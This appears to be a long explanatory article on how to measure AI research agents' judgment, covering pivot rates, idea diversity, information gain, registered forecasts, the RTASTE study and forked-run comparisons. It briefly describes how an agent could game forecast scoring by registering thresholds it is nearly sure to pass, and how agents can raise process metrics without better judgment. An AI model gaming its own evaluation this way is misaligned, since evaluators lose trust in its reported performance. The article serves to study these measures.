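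Real agents change course both too rarely and too often. Yan and colleagues ran two scaffolds, Codex and MLEvolve, on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They counted an edit as a pivot if it changed the main model, the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. People pivoted on 25% of their edits, Codex on 9%, and MLEvolve, which searches a tree of candidate solutions, on 58%. Scores tended to improve in the three edits after a human pivot, whereas MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. Since both scaffolds used the same model, a pivot rate reflects the scaffold at least as much as the model.

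In the same comparison, the strongest people returned to an abandoned approach on 9% of the versions where this was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 opportunities, and MLEvolve never did. A simple count of pivots would not show these returns.

There is some evidence that discouraging early pivots helps. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, six agents tried to rediscover the findings of a published paper in a shared environment, Station. A supervising agent kept the others on their proposed directions for a fixed period, and a regular prompt asked them to reconsider whether their work was worth pursuing. On one task, removing both the supervision and the prompt cut the average project length from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds and the share of findings recovered from 75.8% to 57.9%. Longer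 projects were almost guaranteed under supervision because the supervisor forbade most pivots. It is also unclear whether the supervision or the prompt helped, since both were removed at once.

Agents may change course late for a different reason than people do. People often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, which *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes as escalation of commitment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that mentioning past spending did not make gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, more likely to continue, whereas it shifts people's choices by about 35 percentage points. However, the study's questions stated that continuing had poor prospects. An agent in the middle of a run has to discover that for itself, so it may change course late because it fails to notice the poor prospects.

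### Late improvement and repeated results in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn found that 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score after the first 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. They take this as a sign that newer models more reliably improve their solutions throughout the budget, which is consistent with newer models' higher scores.

Late improvement in an individual run is ambiguous, though. The invented run counts as a late improver only because the agent wasted hours 16 to 28. If the agent had turned to the data right after the baseline and then found nothing better, it would have counted as a failure on this measure. Zou and colleagues found no association between final performance and the share of a run's gain that came in the second half (correlation −0.04 over 324 runs).

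The reseeding rate is easier to interpret. It would show the difference described earlier between the strongest human experts in TasteVal, who measured the noise first, and Fable 5.1, which rarely reseeded. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed this difference in the transcripts they reviewed, and with a table of experiments an evaluator could count the reseeds in every run. An agent that repeated every experiment would have half as much compute for new ideas, so a better measure than the overall rate is the share of small gains that the agent checked with a repeat run before building on them.

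### Diversity of ideas

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, examined whether agents that consider a wider range of ideas do better. They collected 11,000 logs from agents working on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. The agents ran on six models and used about 264,000 GPU-hours in total. Each agent began by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers identified the type of model the agent planned to train in each draft, such as a decision tree or a convolutional network, and calculated the entropy of these types.

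Agents with higher entropy won more medals, which Kaggle awards for placing high enough in a competition. This correlation alone is weak evidence. The models fell into two clusters, with o3 and the two gpt-oss models both more diverse and more successful than the other three, so general ability could explain both. Each agent's entropy is also calculated across its drafts for all 75 tasks, so an agent could have high entropy by picking one suitable type of model per task without considering alternatives. However, the stronger group also tried more types of model within a task, averaging 3.5 in its first five drafts compared with 2.8 for the weaker group.

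Audran-Reiss and colleagues then ran an experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the tasks, with ten seeds and two scaffolds. The normal prompt asked for varied ideas and for drafts of increasing complexity. The altered prompt dropped both requests and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. Under the altered prompt, the share of tasks where the first five drafts used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other.

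Medals are a crude measure because the gap between a bronze medal and the best score is often under 3%, but the less diverse agents also did worse on the share of valid submissions, the average score, the percentile among human competitors, and an Elo ranking of the agents against each other. The share of valid submissions fell from 98% to 92% with one scaffold and 90% with the other.

About half of the fall in medals came from two tasks that involved converting written text to its spoken form. The less diverse agents kept trying to use the language model T5 and running out of time. The more diverse agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Diversity therefore helped partly because agents could recover from failed implementations, which should matter less as agents become better at coding. The researchers also tried to vary diversity by changing the sampling temperature,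 which controls how random a model's output is, but this had no effect on most measures, including medals.

Zou and colleagues found no link between diversity and performance (a correlation of 0.01). They grouped similar versions of the code and divided the number of groups by the number of valid steps, which measures variety over a whole run of 100 steps rather than in the opening ideas. All their agents used GPT-5.4, a much stronger coder than DeepSeek-R1, which may have made diversity less useful as a safeguard. Their correlation also pools tasks whose typical improvements range from about 0.01 to 0.9, which could hide a relationship within each task.

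### Good numbers without good judgment

An agent can improve its process measures by following instructions. Yan and colleagues gave Codex a planning prompt based on the habits of successful people and repeated it every 30 minutes. Codex had spent much of its effort adjusting the weights of models it had already combined, and with the prompt these adjustments fell to about a fifth of their earlier level. The prompt also discouraged relying on a single validation split, and Codex stopped doing so completely, although the strongest people did it in about a quarter of their versions. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, but Codex still divided its effort differently from people. If developers train agents to match such numbers, the numbers will become worse measures of judgment.

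Simple checklists have a similar problem. Combining several models usually helps in Kaggle competitions, and Codex devoted a larger share of its edits to this than the strongest people did. But 78% of those edits only changed the weights, whereas the people more often added a new model. An evaluator who recorded only whether an agent combined models would have rated Codex above the people.

Good values for these measures also differ between tasks. In FML-bench, an agent that kept a change only when it improved the validation score ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth on tasks where they rarely did. Staying with one direction makes sense on the first kind of task but wastes effort on the second. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks after seeing the results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

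A quick start is also a risky target. In *RSIGym* (2026), where agents try to improve an AI system by revising its scaffold or training its model, GPT agents began training after a median of 11 minutes, versus 29 for the other agents. But the two highest overall scores went to Claude agents, which spent longer diagnosing failures and revising the scaffold. On FML-bench, however, agents that beat the baseline sooner tended to finish higher (the correlation between the step of first improvement and the final result was −0.29).

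Finally, pivot rates from short runs are unreliable. Yan and colleagues list ten Codex runs with between 3 and 1,017 edits. In the six longest runs, between 1.6% and 4.8% of the edits were pivots. In the four shortest, the rates were 0%, 0%, 57% and 63%. Pooling all the edits gives a pivot rate of 2.8%, while averaging the ten runs' rates gives 13%. An evaluator should therefore report the number of edits in each run along with its rate.

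## Scoring the value of individual experiments

A table of experiments shows how an agent used its compute, but not whether a particular experiment was worth running. An experiment is worth running if its outcome is uncertain, the result could change what the agent does next, and that change is worth more than the compute. At hour 16 of the invented run, another learning-rate experiment was a poor use of compute because three had already shown no gain beyond the noise, so the agent could have predicted the result. Information theory provides a way to measure how uncertain an outcome is.

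### Expected information gain

Suppose an agent thinks an idea has probability *p* of working. The entropy formula that measured the diversity of ideas, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, also measures the agent's uncertainty when summed over the two possible outcomes, that the idea works or that it doesn't. Entropy is 1 bit at even odds, 0.47 bits when *p* is 10%, and zero when the agent is certain. An experiment's expected information gain is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026).

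A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time is expected to provide more information about an idea with even odds than about an unlikely one. At even odds, the agent starts with 1 bit of entropy. Either result leaves it 80% sure, which is 0.72 bits, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. If the idea has only a 10% chance of being right, the agent starts with 0.469 bits. The test comes out positive 26% of the time, which raises the chance to 31% (0.89 bits), and negative 74% of the time, which lowers it to 2.7% (0.18 bits). The average entropy afterwards is 0.364 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.105 bits.

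Further tests of a failing direction therefore become less and less valuable. Suppose the agent in the invented run began with a 50% chance that the learning-rate schedule could produce an improvement larger than the noise, and that each four-hour experiment was an independent test with 80% accuracy.

| Schedule experiment | Chance before it that the schedule helps | Expected gain | Gain per GPU-hour |
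|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 50% | 0.28 bits | 0.070 |
| Experiment 3 | 20% | 0.18 bits | 0.046 |
| Experiment 4 | 5.9% | 0.07 bits | 0.016 |
| Experiment 5 | 1.5% | 0.02 bits | 0.005 |

If the agent had even odds on the training data, a data experiment at hour 16 would have gained 0.28 bits, about 15 times as much as experiment 5, which also took four hours. The real decline would be slower, because the failure of one warm-up setting is only weak evidence about a different decay setting.

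Dividing by GPU-hours also shows when a short experiment is the better choice. At even prior odds, a one-hour run that is right only 70% of the time gains 0.12 bits, or 0.12 bits per GPU-hour, compared with 0.07 for the four-hour run.

Scoring an experiment by looking only one experiment ahead can be misleading. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that an agent sometimes has to run an uninformative experiment first to make an informative one possible. For example, it might repeat a baseline to measure the noise.

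### Scoring agents' choices in bits

The 50% and 80% in these examples are assumptions, and a log rarely contains such figures. In a simulated world, the evaluator can calculate them, as happens in *BoxingGym*, mentioned earlier. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the evaluator uses the true model to estimate the expected gain of the agent's experiment and compares it with the highest among 100 random experiments, and the shortfall is a form of regret.

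*Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the cost of an experiment. It generated 30 situations in which a change to a language model had improved its results and any of six components might be responsible. The agent chose which components to remove and how many seeds to run. A design cost 1 unit, plus 0.6 for each component removed and 0.35 for each seed, so removing all six with nine seeds cost 7.75. Each design was scored on its information per unit of cost, as a percentage of the highest value among the within-budget designs in a set of 693. Designs over budget scored zero. On average, DeepSeek's designs scored about 76% and Qwen3.8-27B's about 57%.

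To see whether the measure matches human judgment, Arxidin and colleagues had 18 people with graduate research experience compare proposed experiments in 60 scenarios based on published papers. The correlation between their rankings and information per cost averaged 0.73 within a scenario. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each scenario had only four proposals, and some specified the experiment more fully than others, which may have swayed the raters. Nobody ran the experiments, so the study doesn't show that researchers learn more by running high-scoring proposals.

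*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used real results from biology. A model received a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in one type of cancer cell, and chose which of 16 related published experiments to reveal. Igoe and colleagues measured how much the result reduced the uncertainty of a separate model, Ibis0, which they had trained to give reliable probabilities. The first experiment reduced it by 0.023 bits when they picked at random, and by at most 0.062 bits when they let a model choose. The models they tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When they used Ibis0 to calculate the expected gain of every option and picked the highest, the reduction was 0.155 bits.

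That comparison favors the calculation, since versions of Ibis0 both guided the choice of experiment and measured the result. The calculation was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on another measure, the probability given to the correct answer as experiments accumulated. The test also doesn't account for differences in the resources that experiments require.

### Why bits are not the same as usefulness

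The value of information from an experiment is how much better the agent can expect to do by choosing after seeing the result instead of before. An experiment can resolve a lot of uncertainty and still have no value by this measure if no result would change a decision.

The agent in the earlier example has time for one more full experiment. It can test a data filter, which has a 40% chance of lowering the loss by 0.10, or a learning-rate change, which has a 90% chance of lowering it by 0.02. The filter was the better choice. Now suppose the agent could first run a small pilot of either one.

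| Pilot | Information gained | Expected improvement afterwards | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0.040 | 0 |
| Learning-rate change, always right | 0.47 bits | 0.040 | 0 |
| Data filter, right 80% of the time | 0.27 bits | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Data filter, always right | 0.97 bits | 0.051 | 0.011 |

The learning-rate pilot is worthless because even a learning-rate change that is certain to work lowers the loss by only 0.02, so the agent would run the filter whatever the pilot showed. The 80% filter pilot gives fewer bits of information but has some value, because a negative result would make the agent switch to the learning-rate change. Whether a pilot is worth running also depends on how much compute it uses. The data experiments in the invented run lowered the loss by 0.18 in 12 GPU-hours, or 0.015 per GPU-hour. At that rate, even the perfect filter pilot, with a value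 of 0.011, is worth at most about 43 minutes of GPU time.

Agents often run experiments whose results can no longer affect the answer. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) asked agents which of nine optimizers (the algorithms that update a model's weights during training) to adopt. An optimizer qualified only if it trained fast enough and reached a clearly lower loss than the baseline. The training logs were enough to rule out eight of the nine within the first half hour. In a typical attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 still ran every optimizer to the end, 50 runs in all. Its answer was right but took 19.0 hours on four GPUs, while a careful schedule would have taken 4.0. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so the attempt would have scored highly on utilisation.

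In Pakhomov and colleagues' study of nine tasks, agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. The study kept only tasks on which agents wasted time, so these shares don't show how common such waste is. All experiments ran on a simulated GPU that replayed recorded training runs. Telling two Claude models to keep the GPUs busy raised the share of time they spent on unneeded work from 21% to 26%, mostly because they launched more of the available runs.

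It helped much more to make the agent write down, before any job started, what each job was for and which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. A program then ran the plan and stopped jobs that were no longer needed. Across five models, this removed 82% of the excess time over the careful schedule, though Pakhomov and colleagues had tuned the system on the same tasks. The method also depended on the agent planning to check early results. In a task where 24 of 49 training runs were enough, 21 of 48 plans included no such check.

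ComputeWise can label work as unnecessary because each task comes with a rule for the final decision. Open-ended research has no such rule, and a run that doesn't affect the current decision may still provide useful information. An evaluator can instead ask the agent to say before a run what result it expects and what it would do after each possible result.

### Forecasts registered before the run

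A registered forecast consists of a threshold and a probability that the agent commits to before the experiment starts. In the invented run, the agent might register a 30% chance that a slower decay will bring the loss below 3.47, 0.02 better than its best so far. The evaluator can then see how uncertain the agent was and compare its expectations with the results.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, describe a good way to log such commitments. Their agents trained simulated four-legged robots to walk through obstacles and kept a card for every experiment. On each card, the agent wrote its reason for the experiment, the expected result and the condition that would falsify its hypothesis. The system locked these entries when the run began and later added the outcome. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points, but its hypothesis was recorded as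 falsified because the agent had set a threshold of 3 points. In two versions of the system, the agents falsified about three-quarters of their hypotheses. Adding a probability to the card would let an evaluator score the forecasts too.

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Experiment 5 came out at 3.49, so *o* is 0 and the agent's 30% forecast would score (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A 70% forecast would have scored 0.49, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

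Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21 on average, while forecasts of 10% and 50% both score 0.25. One forecast is weak evidence of an agent's judgment, because a lucky guess can beat a well-reasoned probability, so evaluators need dozens.

A model can get a poor Brier score because its probabilities are badly scaled, even when it ranks ideas well. In Igoe and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three-quarters of the time. Yet their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning 50% to every hypothesis, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

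### The RTASTE study

Kanke's study, run in October 2026, is the fullest test of whether agents can judge their own proposed experiments. It produced the 415 experiments that showed how much the coder can matter. Six models each worked on seven papers from August and September, with access to the papers' code. Each model worked on every paper once alone and once as a team of copies, and proposed five experiments each time. One attempt failed because the provider refused the requests, which left 83 sets of five experiments.

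For each of five experiments, the agent registered a hypothesis, a method, and a threshold for one measured number. After committing to all five, it gave the probability of meeting each threshold and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A fresh copy of the same model gave its own probabilities and ranking after reading only the paper and the five registrations.

Separate agents then tried to implement all the experiments, including those ranked last, to show whether the ranking agents had placed better experiments below their favourites. They had at most 45 minutes on one machine. Kanke deleted the submitted results and reran each evaluation on a new machine, which produced a result for 412 experiments. Three model judges, with the weaknesses described earlier, then rated the experiments and ranked each set of five. Including implementation, a set cost $15 on average when a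 model worked alone and $24 when it worked as a team.

The judges considered 194 of the agents' 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Teams proposed 0.71 more sound, valuable and new experiments per set than single agents, but the interval (−0.10 to 1.52) includes zero.

#### Forecasts and first choices

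The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base-rate forecast that gave every experiment the success rate on the other six papers. The agents scored only 0.006 better than the fresh copies, with an interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The agents therefore knew something about their experiments, but there is no clear evidence that they knew more than a reader could work out from their proposals. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models gave a better score, 0.179.

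One possible reason is that each registration had to be complete enough for another agent to implement, so it may already have contained most of what the proposer knew. An agent's private notes in the middle of a run could give it a larger advantage.

The agents' rankings were also of limited use. The experiment an agent ranked highest was the one the judges valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well, trailing the agent's top-ranked choice by 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of sets.

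The agents seem to have favoured safe experiments. Their first choices met the threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. They also tended to write the obvious experiments first. The judges similarly ranked sound experiments higher when they met the threshold, mostly because those experiments gave clearer evidence. The 38% may therefore partly reflect a shared preference for experiments that work. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so their ranking had no consequences. An agent with a limited budget might think harder about the order.

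#### The agents set their own thresholds

An agent that chooses its own threshold also chooses how hard its forecast will be. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the lower or upper end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is a much harder test to meet than requiring the measured value to pass it. The last column below shows the approximate score someone would get by always forecasting each model's actual success rate.

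| Model that proposed the experiments | Thresholds met | Agent's Brier score | Fresh copy's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.24 |

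Astra looks like a far better forecaster than Opus 5.5, but much of its lead comes from setting thresholds that it rarely met. Its Brier score is 25% below that of the constant forecast, and Opus 5.5's is 20% below. An agent could get a Brier score close to zero by registering a threshold that it is almost sure to pass and forecasting 99%. The pass-or-fail result of such an experiment would give at most 0.08 bits of information on average. Evaluators should therefore report how uncertain the outcomes were alongside the Brier score.

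An experiment can also miss its threshold and still be informative. For one paper, four agents each proposed testing whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewing models judged that all four results supported the idea, but three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and met it, while the fourth had set it at 8 and missed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. Of the sound experiments that met their threshold, 20% were inconclusive.

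### Predicting the score itself

An evaluator can avoid thresholds by asking a model to predict an experiment's score. Accurate predictions are useful because they let a researcher skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this kind of prediction on 1,173 finished experiments from 120 runs on four TasteVal tasks. The model read the task, the description of one experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments in that run, then predicted the new validation score.

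To combine tasks with different scales, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, then capped the result at 2. For comparison, always predicting the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561.

Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors because results vary with the random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds and estimated this noise floor at 0.211. The true floor is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

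The models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and the noise floor, with an error of roughly 0.41. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031). The test compares models only with simple rules, so it doesn't show how well a good researcher would predict the same scores.

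The cap also hides differences in accuracy on the experiments that matter most. Before experiment 8 in the invented run, the loss had changed by an average of only 0.008 between experiments. Filtering the data then lowered it from 3.49 to 3.41. A model that predicted 3.45 would have foreseen half of the improvement, but the cap would reduce its scaled error from 4.8 to 2, the same score as a model that predicted no change.

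## Restarting a run at a decision and comparing the alternatives

Even an accurate forecast covers only the experiment the agent ran. At hour 16 of the invented run, the agent tried a slower learning-rate decay, and its log can't show what final loss it would have reached if it had worked on the training data instead. An evaluator can find out by restarting the run from that point and trying the other option.

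One way to compare the alternatives is to cut the log at hour 16, ask a model what it would do next, and have a judge who has read the rest of the log compare the answer with what the agent did. This requires no experiments. Another way, which takes much more compute, is to restore the agent's saved state once for each option, make it take that option, and let it work to the end of its budget. Each restarted copy is a fork, and each run from a fork to the end is a continuation.

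### Asking models for the next step

The prompt can be short. An evaluator can take the one Trehan and Chopra wrote for their forced-choice questions and remove the two options, so that the model has to come up with the training data on its own.

Anthropic asked an open question of this kind in its June 2026 study of the 129 truncated records mentioned earlier. The records came from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026, each cut off just before a researcher took a detour. Various Claude models proposed a next step from each record. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

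Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's step 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The 13-point gap is barely larger than the margin of error for 129 moments. The comparison covers nine models but none newer than Mythos Preview, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

#### Why detours favour the model

Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment, because every moment in the set is a detour. To see how much this can matter, suppose a researcher and a model each propose a good step 70% of the time, independently of each other, and the judge picks at random when both steps are good or both are poor.

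| Moments in the test | How often the equally good model wins |
|---|---|
| Only those where the researcher's step was poor | 85% |
| Only those where the researcher's step was good | 35% |
| All moments | 50% |

A score of 64% on detours doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Detours are probably harder than ordinary moments, which would lower the model's score, so the 85% is not a benchmark for real sessions. Some of the detours may also have started as Claude's suggestions, because the researchers were already working with Claude.

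#### What the control set fixes

To check for bias in the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that preferred anything a Claude model wrote would have favoured the models here too, so the result rules out that bias.

Comparing the detours with the control set doesn't rule out a judge that looks only at the ending. The judge can see that the researcher's step went badly on the detours, and can presumably see that it went well on the control set. A judge that marked the researcher down for every bad ending and up for every good one would also produce a high figure on the detours and a low one on the control set.

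The two figures don't combine into a fair average either. The control set has the opposite bias, because a model that proposes the same strong step as the researcher can't win. Weighting the figures would require knowing how common each kind of moment is, and many ordinary moments belong to neither set. If detours made up a tenth of all moments and the rest resembled the control set, a model that scored 64% on detours and 20% on the control set would win about 24% of the time. If detours made up half, it would win 42% of the time.

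An evaluator could test the judge more directly by giving it a deliberately weak proposal for each detour. If the weak proposals often beat the researcher's step, the judge is rewarding any departure from a step that failed.

#### When the judge rewards luck

A judge who knows the outcome can also mistake a lucky guess for good judgment, the same hindsight bias that affects people who read logs. Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and the evidence makes a faulty data loader 60% likely, a memory leak 30% likely and a stray debugging flag 10% likely. Checking the data loader first is the best bet, but over 100 such crashes, it will be the wrong place to start about 40 times.

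Suppose two models are tested on the 40 detours. One checks the data loader first, as the researcher did, so it never does better than the researcher. The other always suspects a memory leak and is right on 30 of the 40, or 75%. Over all 100 crashes, however, the first model would be right on 60 and the second on 30. A test made up only of failed bets therefore penalizes a model for making the same sensible bet as the researcher. The control set would reveal the second model's weakness, because that model would be wrong on all 60 crashes where the researcher was right.

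The same problem affects the study's practical ceiling. Anthropic set it by scoring "ideal" next steps written by a model that could see the whole session, including the ending. Those steps contain some information that was not available at the time, so a model can score below the ceiling without making a mistake.

As with human raters, a second score given without knowing how the session ended would help. But neither score can show what the model's proposal would have led to unless it was eventually tried in the session.

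### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

An evaluator can check whether a model proposes what the researchers did next, without judging which step was better. Gong and colleagues did this with decisions extracted from the commit histories of published projects. A model reads a project's first few decisions and predicts the next one. A model judge then gives the prediction up to two points for acting on the same part of the project as the researchers did, such as the optimizer, and up to two for taking the same kind of action, such as replacing or extending it. Exact settings don't count, so predicting a batch size of 128 when the researchers chose 32 earns all four points.

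Gong and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite make predictions for 134 held-out projects, with and without help drawn from 19 other projects. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the predictions, and these are the average scores out of 4.

| Help given to the model | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Decision histories of the two most similar projects | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
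| Advice distilled from final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Advice distilled from decision histories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

The advice from decision histories worked best at every length, which suggests that these histories contain something about the research process that papers leave out. But all the scores are low. Predicting that the researchers would replace the tokenizer when they actually replaced the optimizer earns two points, because both are replacements, and the average prediction scored lower than that. Without advice, scores stopped improving once the model could see about three to five earlier decisions.

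The judge was reliable at the extremes, scoring paraphrases of the real decision 4.00 and unrelated decisions about 0.1. Decisions written to deserve 2 points received 2.39 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.68 from Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also scored the predictions themselves about 0.2 higher than Sol did. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

A more basic problem with using the method to measure research judgment is that it rewards a model for repeating researchers' mistakes. At hour 16 of the invented run, the next step was another schedule experiment, so a model that proposed a shorter warm-up would score close to 4, while one that proposed removing near-empty pages from the training data would score close to 0. Researchers in the dataset later replaced or abandoned almost a quarter of their decisions, and a model scores as well for predicting one of those as for predicting a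 decision that lasted.

The score encourages the model to predict common choices. When no other rule gives a clear answer, the best-performing advice tells the model to predict a small extension or replacement of the most recent decision, because that is what researchers most often did. In the invented run, this rule would keep the agent on the schedule. The model also can't tell whether a direction has stalled, because it sees the earlier decisions without their results. The pipeline removes notebook outputs and doesn't read the contents of experiment logs.

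*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* compares larger pieces of work. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, received the central idea of each of 152 papers from ICLR 2026 and wrote an experiment plan, which a model judge checked against a list of items from the real plan. The plans scored 0.36 out of 1 on average. They matched the purpose of the researchers' experiments (0.52) better than the experimental setup (0.31), and often defaulted to common models and standard metrics. The evaluators chose an old model because its training data ended before the papers appeared. On 20 examples, the plan scores correlated with human ratings at 0.64. A poor match is only weak evidence of poor judgment, as it is when no later paper resembles a proposal.

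### Running both options to the end

Continuations measure what each option leads to, without relying on anyone's opinion. The evaluator restores the state at the decision, forces option A, and lets the agent finish the run. After repeating this *n* times for each option, the estimated effect of the choice is the mean final score after A minus the mean final score after B:

Effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / *n* − (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ) / *n*

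Suppose an evaluator forks the invented run after experiment 4, at hour 16. Option A is the slower decay the agent chose, and option B is removing near-empty pages from the training data. The final validation losses, also invented, are as follows.

| Next experiment | Five continuations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: slower decay | 3.31, 3.35, 3.41, 3.33, 3.49 | 3.378 |
| B: remove near-empty pages | 3.29, 3.31, 3.28, 3.33, 3.30 | 3.302 |

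Choosing the slower decay made the agent's loss worse by about 0.076 (3.378 − 3.302). Averaging over continuations also reduces the effect of luck, because a good choice that fails in one continuation can succeed in the other four.

The results after option A vary more because the agent turned to the data at different times, and in the worst continuation it never did. Without that continuation, the effect would shrink to 0.048. The estimate therefore depends on both the choice and how well the agent recovers from a poor one. If the agent always turned to the data right after the slower decay, the mistake would waste only four GPU-hours.

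Each continuation uses the remaining 24 GPU-hours, so the comparison takes 2 × 5 × 24 = 240 GPU-hours, six times as much as the original run. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for TasteVal, the GPU time would cost $600. An average Opus 5.5 run in TasteVal had about $182 in other costs over 40 GPU-hours. If those costs grow in proportion to GPU-hours, the ten continuations would add about $1,100, for a total of about $1,700 to assess one decision. Two experts could review the same decision for about $40.

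Stopping the continuations early would save money but favour options that produce gains quickly. In the three-direction problem used earlier to explain regret, working on the schedule is well ahead of working on the training data after two experiments but well behind after four.

#### Reusing the results

Once an evaluator has measured the effect, testing other models on the same decision takes little compute, because the evaluator can restore the state and read each model's next message without running the experiment. If a model chose the schedule in 15 of 20 attempts and the data in the other 5, its expected loss from this decision would be 0.75 × 0.076 = 0.057. The measured effect provides a better answer key, but the key still depends on the abilities of the agent that ran the continuations. A stronger agent might get more out of either option.

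*Davinci-Tool* (2026), which uses forks to train agents that work with tools, also saves compute, by reusing the original run as the continuation for the choice the agent made. With *K* options at each of *B* forks, it needs at most 1 + *B*(*K* − 1) complete runs. Two options before each of experiments 2 to 10 in the invented run would take ten runs, including the original. The model continues without randomness in its output, so differences between the runs come from the choice at the fork.

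One continuation per option is not enough for most research, because training results vary with the random seed even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Reusing the original run can also bias the comparison. If the evaluator picked a decision because the run went badly afterwards, counting that run as a continuation of the option the agent chose makes that option look worse than it is.

#### Forcing a choice without giving a hint

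An evaluator could force option B by telling the agent to filter the training data, but the agent may then infer that somebody knows the data is the problem. It might keep working on the data for the rest of the run, and the measured effect would include the value of the hint. The evaluator could instead write the choice into the record as the agent's own next action, but that can confuse the agent if its previous message argued for a slower decay.

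Whichever method the evaluator picks, they should treat both options the same way, including the one the agent originally chose. They should also force only the next experiment. Forcing the agent to stay with a direction for three experiments would instead measure the value of that direction.

### What to save for a faithful restart

A restarted agent needs everything that could affect its next choices, and the log holds only part of it.

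| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Messages, reasoning and the agent's own notes | The agent forgets why it ruled out an idea and tries it again |
| Code, data, trained models and installed software | Experiments crash or give different results |
| Jobs that are still running | The agent waits for a result that will never arrive |
| Remaining GPU-hours, money and time | The agent plans for the wrong budget |
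| Versions of the model, its scaffold and any subagents | An upgrade changes the results |
| Web pages and search results | The agent finds a paper that appeared after the original run |

The simplest approach is to save a snapshot before every experiment, because an evaluator often doesn't know in advance which decisions will matter. The other approach is to replay the run from the start. *RetraQ* (2026), a robotics study, does this with the same random seeds, so each replay reaches the same state before the options diverge. Replaying the invented run would use another 16 GPU-hours per fork unless the evaluator had stored the earlier results to feed back to the agent.

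Some states are impossible to restore exactly, such as that of a shared computing cluster that other people were using at the time. In its physical robot experiments, *RetraQ* grouped runs that began with the robot's joints in similar positions. An evaluator of research agents could likewise accept an approximate restart, but would have to ensure that differences between the starting states don't favour one option.

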